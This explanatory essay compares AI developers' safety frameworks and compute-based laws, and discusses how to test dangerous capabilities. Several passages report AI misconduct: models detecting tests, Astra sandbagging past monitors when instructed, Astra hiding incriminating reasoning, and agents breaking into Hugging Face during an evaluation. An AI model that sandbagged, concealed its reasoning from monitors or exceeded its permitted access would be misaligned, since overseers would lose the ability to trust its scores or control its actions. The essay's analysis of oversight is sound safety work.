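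OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI gives no details of its capability tests.

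Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it starts applying safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Four, described in words | High and Critical, in three areas | Critical Capability Levels, plus new Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
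| What follows | Planned safeguards, and a risk report that argues whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Safeguards, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The company's own governance bodies |

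In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

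Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research and lacks adequate safeguards if the company has either a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that all competitors at that level have catastrophic risk under control. Neither condition is met if a less careful rival is close behind, which seems the most likely situation. Anthropic says it might pause anyway, but outsiders can no longer tell from the threshold alone what the company will do when a model crosses it.

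At all three companies, insiders judge the evidence. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the Tracked Capability Levels but calls the new governance section thin and says there is little external accountability. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses its automated-research threshold and the published risk report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for one. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its severe-risk assessment team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

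Outside reviewers cannot always publish the evidence behind their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got unusual access in October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgment largely on trust, though this is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

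### Laws that start from training compute

The EU's rules for high-risk uses depend on what a system is for. Its separate rules for general-purpose models depend partly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American state laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones, also depend partly on training compute.

| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties | Applies from |
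| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents | January 2026 |
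| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | January 2027 |

A European code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk they would accept, and consider four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other US states are following California and New York. METR's January 2026 guide for AI companies' staff also covers Illinois's SB 315.

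None of these laws sets the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. California requires large developers to publish a framework that defines their own thresholds, so the state can punish a company for ignoring its framework but can't easily object that the framework is too lax.

The US government has more discretion over releases than its formal policy suggests. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this licensing in practice. The Information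 reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Legislators use compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives:

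6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's rules for systemic risk would presumably cover this model, but California's law wouldn't. Training on this scale is very expensive, so a compute threshold spares universities and small companies.

Compute is a poor measure of danger because better methods achieve the same ability with less of it. If efficiency tripled every year, an example used in Anthropic's policy, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The newer model would be just as dangerous, but it would fall well below the threshold in California's law and only just above the EU's. Compute is therefore better for deciding which developers must test their models than which models they may release.

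### Showing that an ability is absent

A medical student tries hard in an exam because she wants to pass, but a developer that must show that its model lacks a dangerous ability can release the model sooner and more cheaply if the score is low. The developer therefore has little commercial reason to work hard at drawing out the ability, and its testers may give the model poor tools, prompt it badly or stop too soon.

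Even a thorough test can miss a rare success. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who try it 300 times have about a 74% chance of never seeing it succeed. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts should expect about ten successes, and will know which attempts worked because they give him access to the computer.

Refusals can also hide an ability. A model may refuse to answer a question about weapons that it could answer well, and users often find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. Developers therefore test versions of the model that they haven't trained to refuse.

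Anthropic's original policy set numerical standards for elicitation, such as spending 1% of the model's compute on it and leaving a sixfold buffer below the threshold. In 2024 the company replaced these with a general requirement to match the effort of potential attackers, and admitted that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to say how big the buffer should be. Matching attackers is the right aim, but they can keep working for as long as the model is available, while testers have only a few weeks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of a dozen companies and found that only seven covered elicitation.

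Falling below every threshold is also no evidence that a model is fit for a job. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 after concluding it was below the company's High level. In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o chose the right response to their symptoms no more often than the control group. A company that advertised a triage assistant as having "passed all safety thresholds" would be telling hospitals only that the model seemed unable to cause certain catastrophes.

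### Two models that developers could not clear

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every earlier model had needed only ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, included software that screens conversations for help with weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. Some of them had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic published these results in the model's system card, its report on testing:

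| Help available | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 |

Opus 4 therefore multiplied the average score by about 2.5. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an increase of up to 2.8 times as an acceptable addition to the risk, and one of 5 times or more as significant. Taken as a single number, the result was within the acceptable range, but the margins of error were wide. If both averages were at the edges of their ranges, the true increase could have been as low as 1.3 times (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 times (76 ÷ 12).

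The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model's release without new safeguards only if the model was sufficiently far from the capability threshold. Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out the danger with Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards, while stating that it hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold. It also had to confirm that Opus 4 didn't need anything stronger than ASL-3. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

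This was a sensible way to handle the doubt. If Anthropic was wrong, some biologists would find the model unhelpfully cautious, which is a small harm compared with the alternative. But nobody knows how well the trial predicts whether people could make a weapon, and that probably won't change, because the trial scored written plans and nobody can check the scores by letting people carry the plans out.

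OpenAI faced a similar situation in August 2026 with a model called Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, because of strong early results, it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

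After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold, the first to do so. Two days later OpenAI released it to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with extra protections against misuse. So OpenAI can release a model that reaches even the higher of its thresholds, but it has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Whether the release was safe depends entirely on whether that argument is right.

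### Abilities that outgrow the tests

Developers need tests that a dangerous model would pass and a harmless one would fail, but these are getting harder to write. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2026 METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. METR has since added harder tasks, but long tasks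 are expensive to calibrate because someone has to spend days doing them.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can tolerate that error, but a capability threshold is a level, so it depends on the time horizon itself, which is the less reliable estimate.

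Tasks that need judgment are even harder to test, because a computer can't mark the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the designs was useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A few subjective tasks scored by a handful of people may not show when a model moves from nearly useful to useful, which is the change that matters for a threshold on automated research.

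Even a good measurement can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if it sees or expects two years' progress in one, compared with the pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly responsible. Newsroom America says METR's October assessment found that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. That would not necessarily meet the threshold. If AI doubled the pace of research while a shortage of chips halved it, overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July that it wouldn't count such a case, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

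### What a model would do, as well as what it can do

A model that behaves differently under test can mislead its developer about both what it can do and how it will behave. This makes the developer's problem harder than a driving examiner's. A driver can pass his test by driving carefully and then speed afterwards, but examiners know this and leave his later behaviour to the police.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported models that write, in their step-by-step reasoning, that a scenario looks like a test. Anthropic's policy warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A model that detects a test could behave better than usual or sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was able to sandbag without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had told the model to do this, so the experiment doesn't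 show that Astra tends to sandbag on its own. But it weakens every argument that rests on a low score, because a developer now has to show that the model wasn't sandbagging.

For this reason, developers also collect evidence about a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. According to Anthropic's policy, when sabotage first becomes a plausible risk, a developer can mostly argue that the model isn't capable of it, but as models improve, the developer also needs controls on the model and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

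OpenAI tested Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, and realistic tasks are harder to recognise as tests. But OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. If the monitors relied partly on that reasoning, some of the fall in flags could reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

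OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a further kind of evidence, which comes from detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The concern that a model might behave differently in tests is roughly a claim about the internal mechanism that produces its answers, not about understanding in Searle's sense, since even a model that understood every rule perfectly could still break them. A model can only behave differently in tests if something inside it responds to the difference between a test and real use. Researchers who found that mechanism would have good reason to distrust the model's scores, even reassuring ones.

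Someone who holds the competence-only view can again ask for more realistic tests, since a disposition is just behaviour in a wider range of situations. Such tests are enough for a triage assistant that neglects warfarin, because it will do so whether or not anyone is testing. They work less well when the concern is that a model behaves differently under testing, because testers can only imitate untested conditions or watch the model in real use. Evidence from inside the model is most valuable in these cases, though OpenAI and Anthropic haven't yet specified in their frameworks how much of it would be enough.

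### Whether pre-release tests are the wrong target

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks regulators should stop concentrating on capability. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that everyone is capable of crime, yet the law holds people responsible only after they act. A test before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting that a general-purpose system might meet, including tools not yet invented. He would keep such tests as a baseline and put most of the effort into continuous, independent assessment of what systems do in use. Stoica has a commercial interest in this kind of evaluation, because one of the several AI companies he chairs, Arena, ranks models by users' votes on their answers.

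His objection to relying on tests is sound for most uses of AI, and the failures of models that passed exams support it. But capability thresholds deal with irreversible harms. No company could compensate the victims of a man-made pandemic, and a developer that has published a model's weights (its parameters) can't take them back.

The comparison with people is also incomplete. Societies do restrict dangerous capabilities before anyone misuses them, for example by banning private citizens from keeping nerve gas. They can leave most people's abilities unregulated because one criminal can do only limited harm, whereas thousands of copies of a model can work at once.

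In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model responsible was not publicly available, so rules about deployed behaviour or a test just before launch would have come too late. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, putting its largest planned training run on hold and extending its monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also decided to rewrite its framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems.

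OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the model that broke out. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The continuous oversight Stoica wants is expensive, so a developer has to decide which models to watch most closely. To decide well, it needs some estimate of what each model can do.
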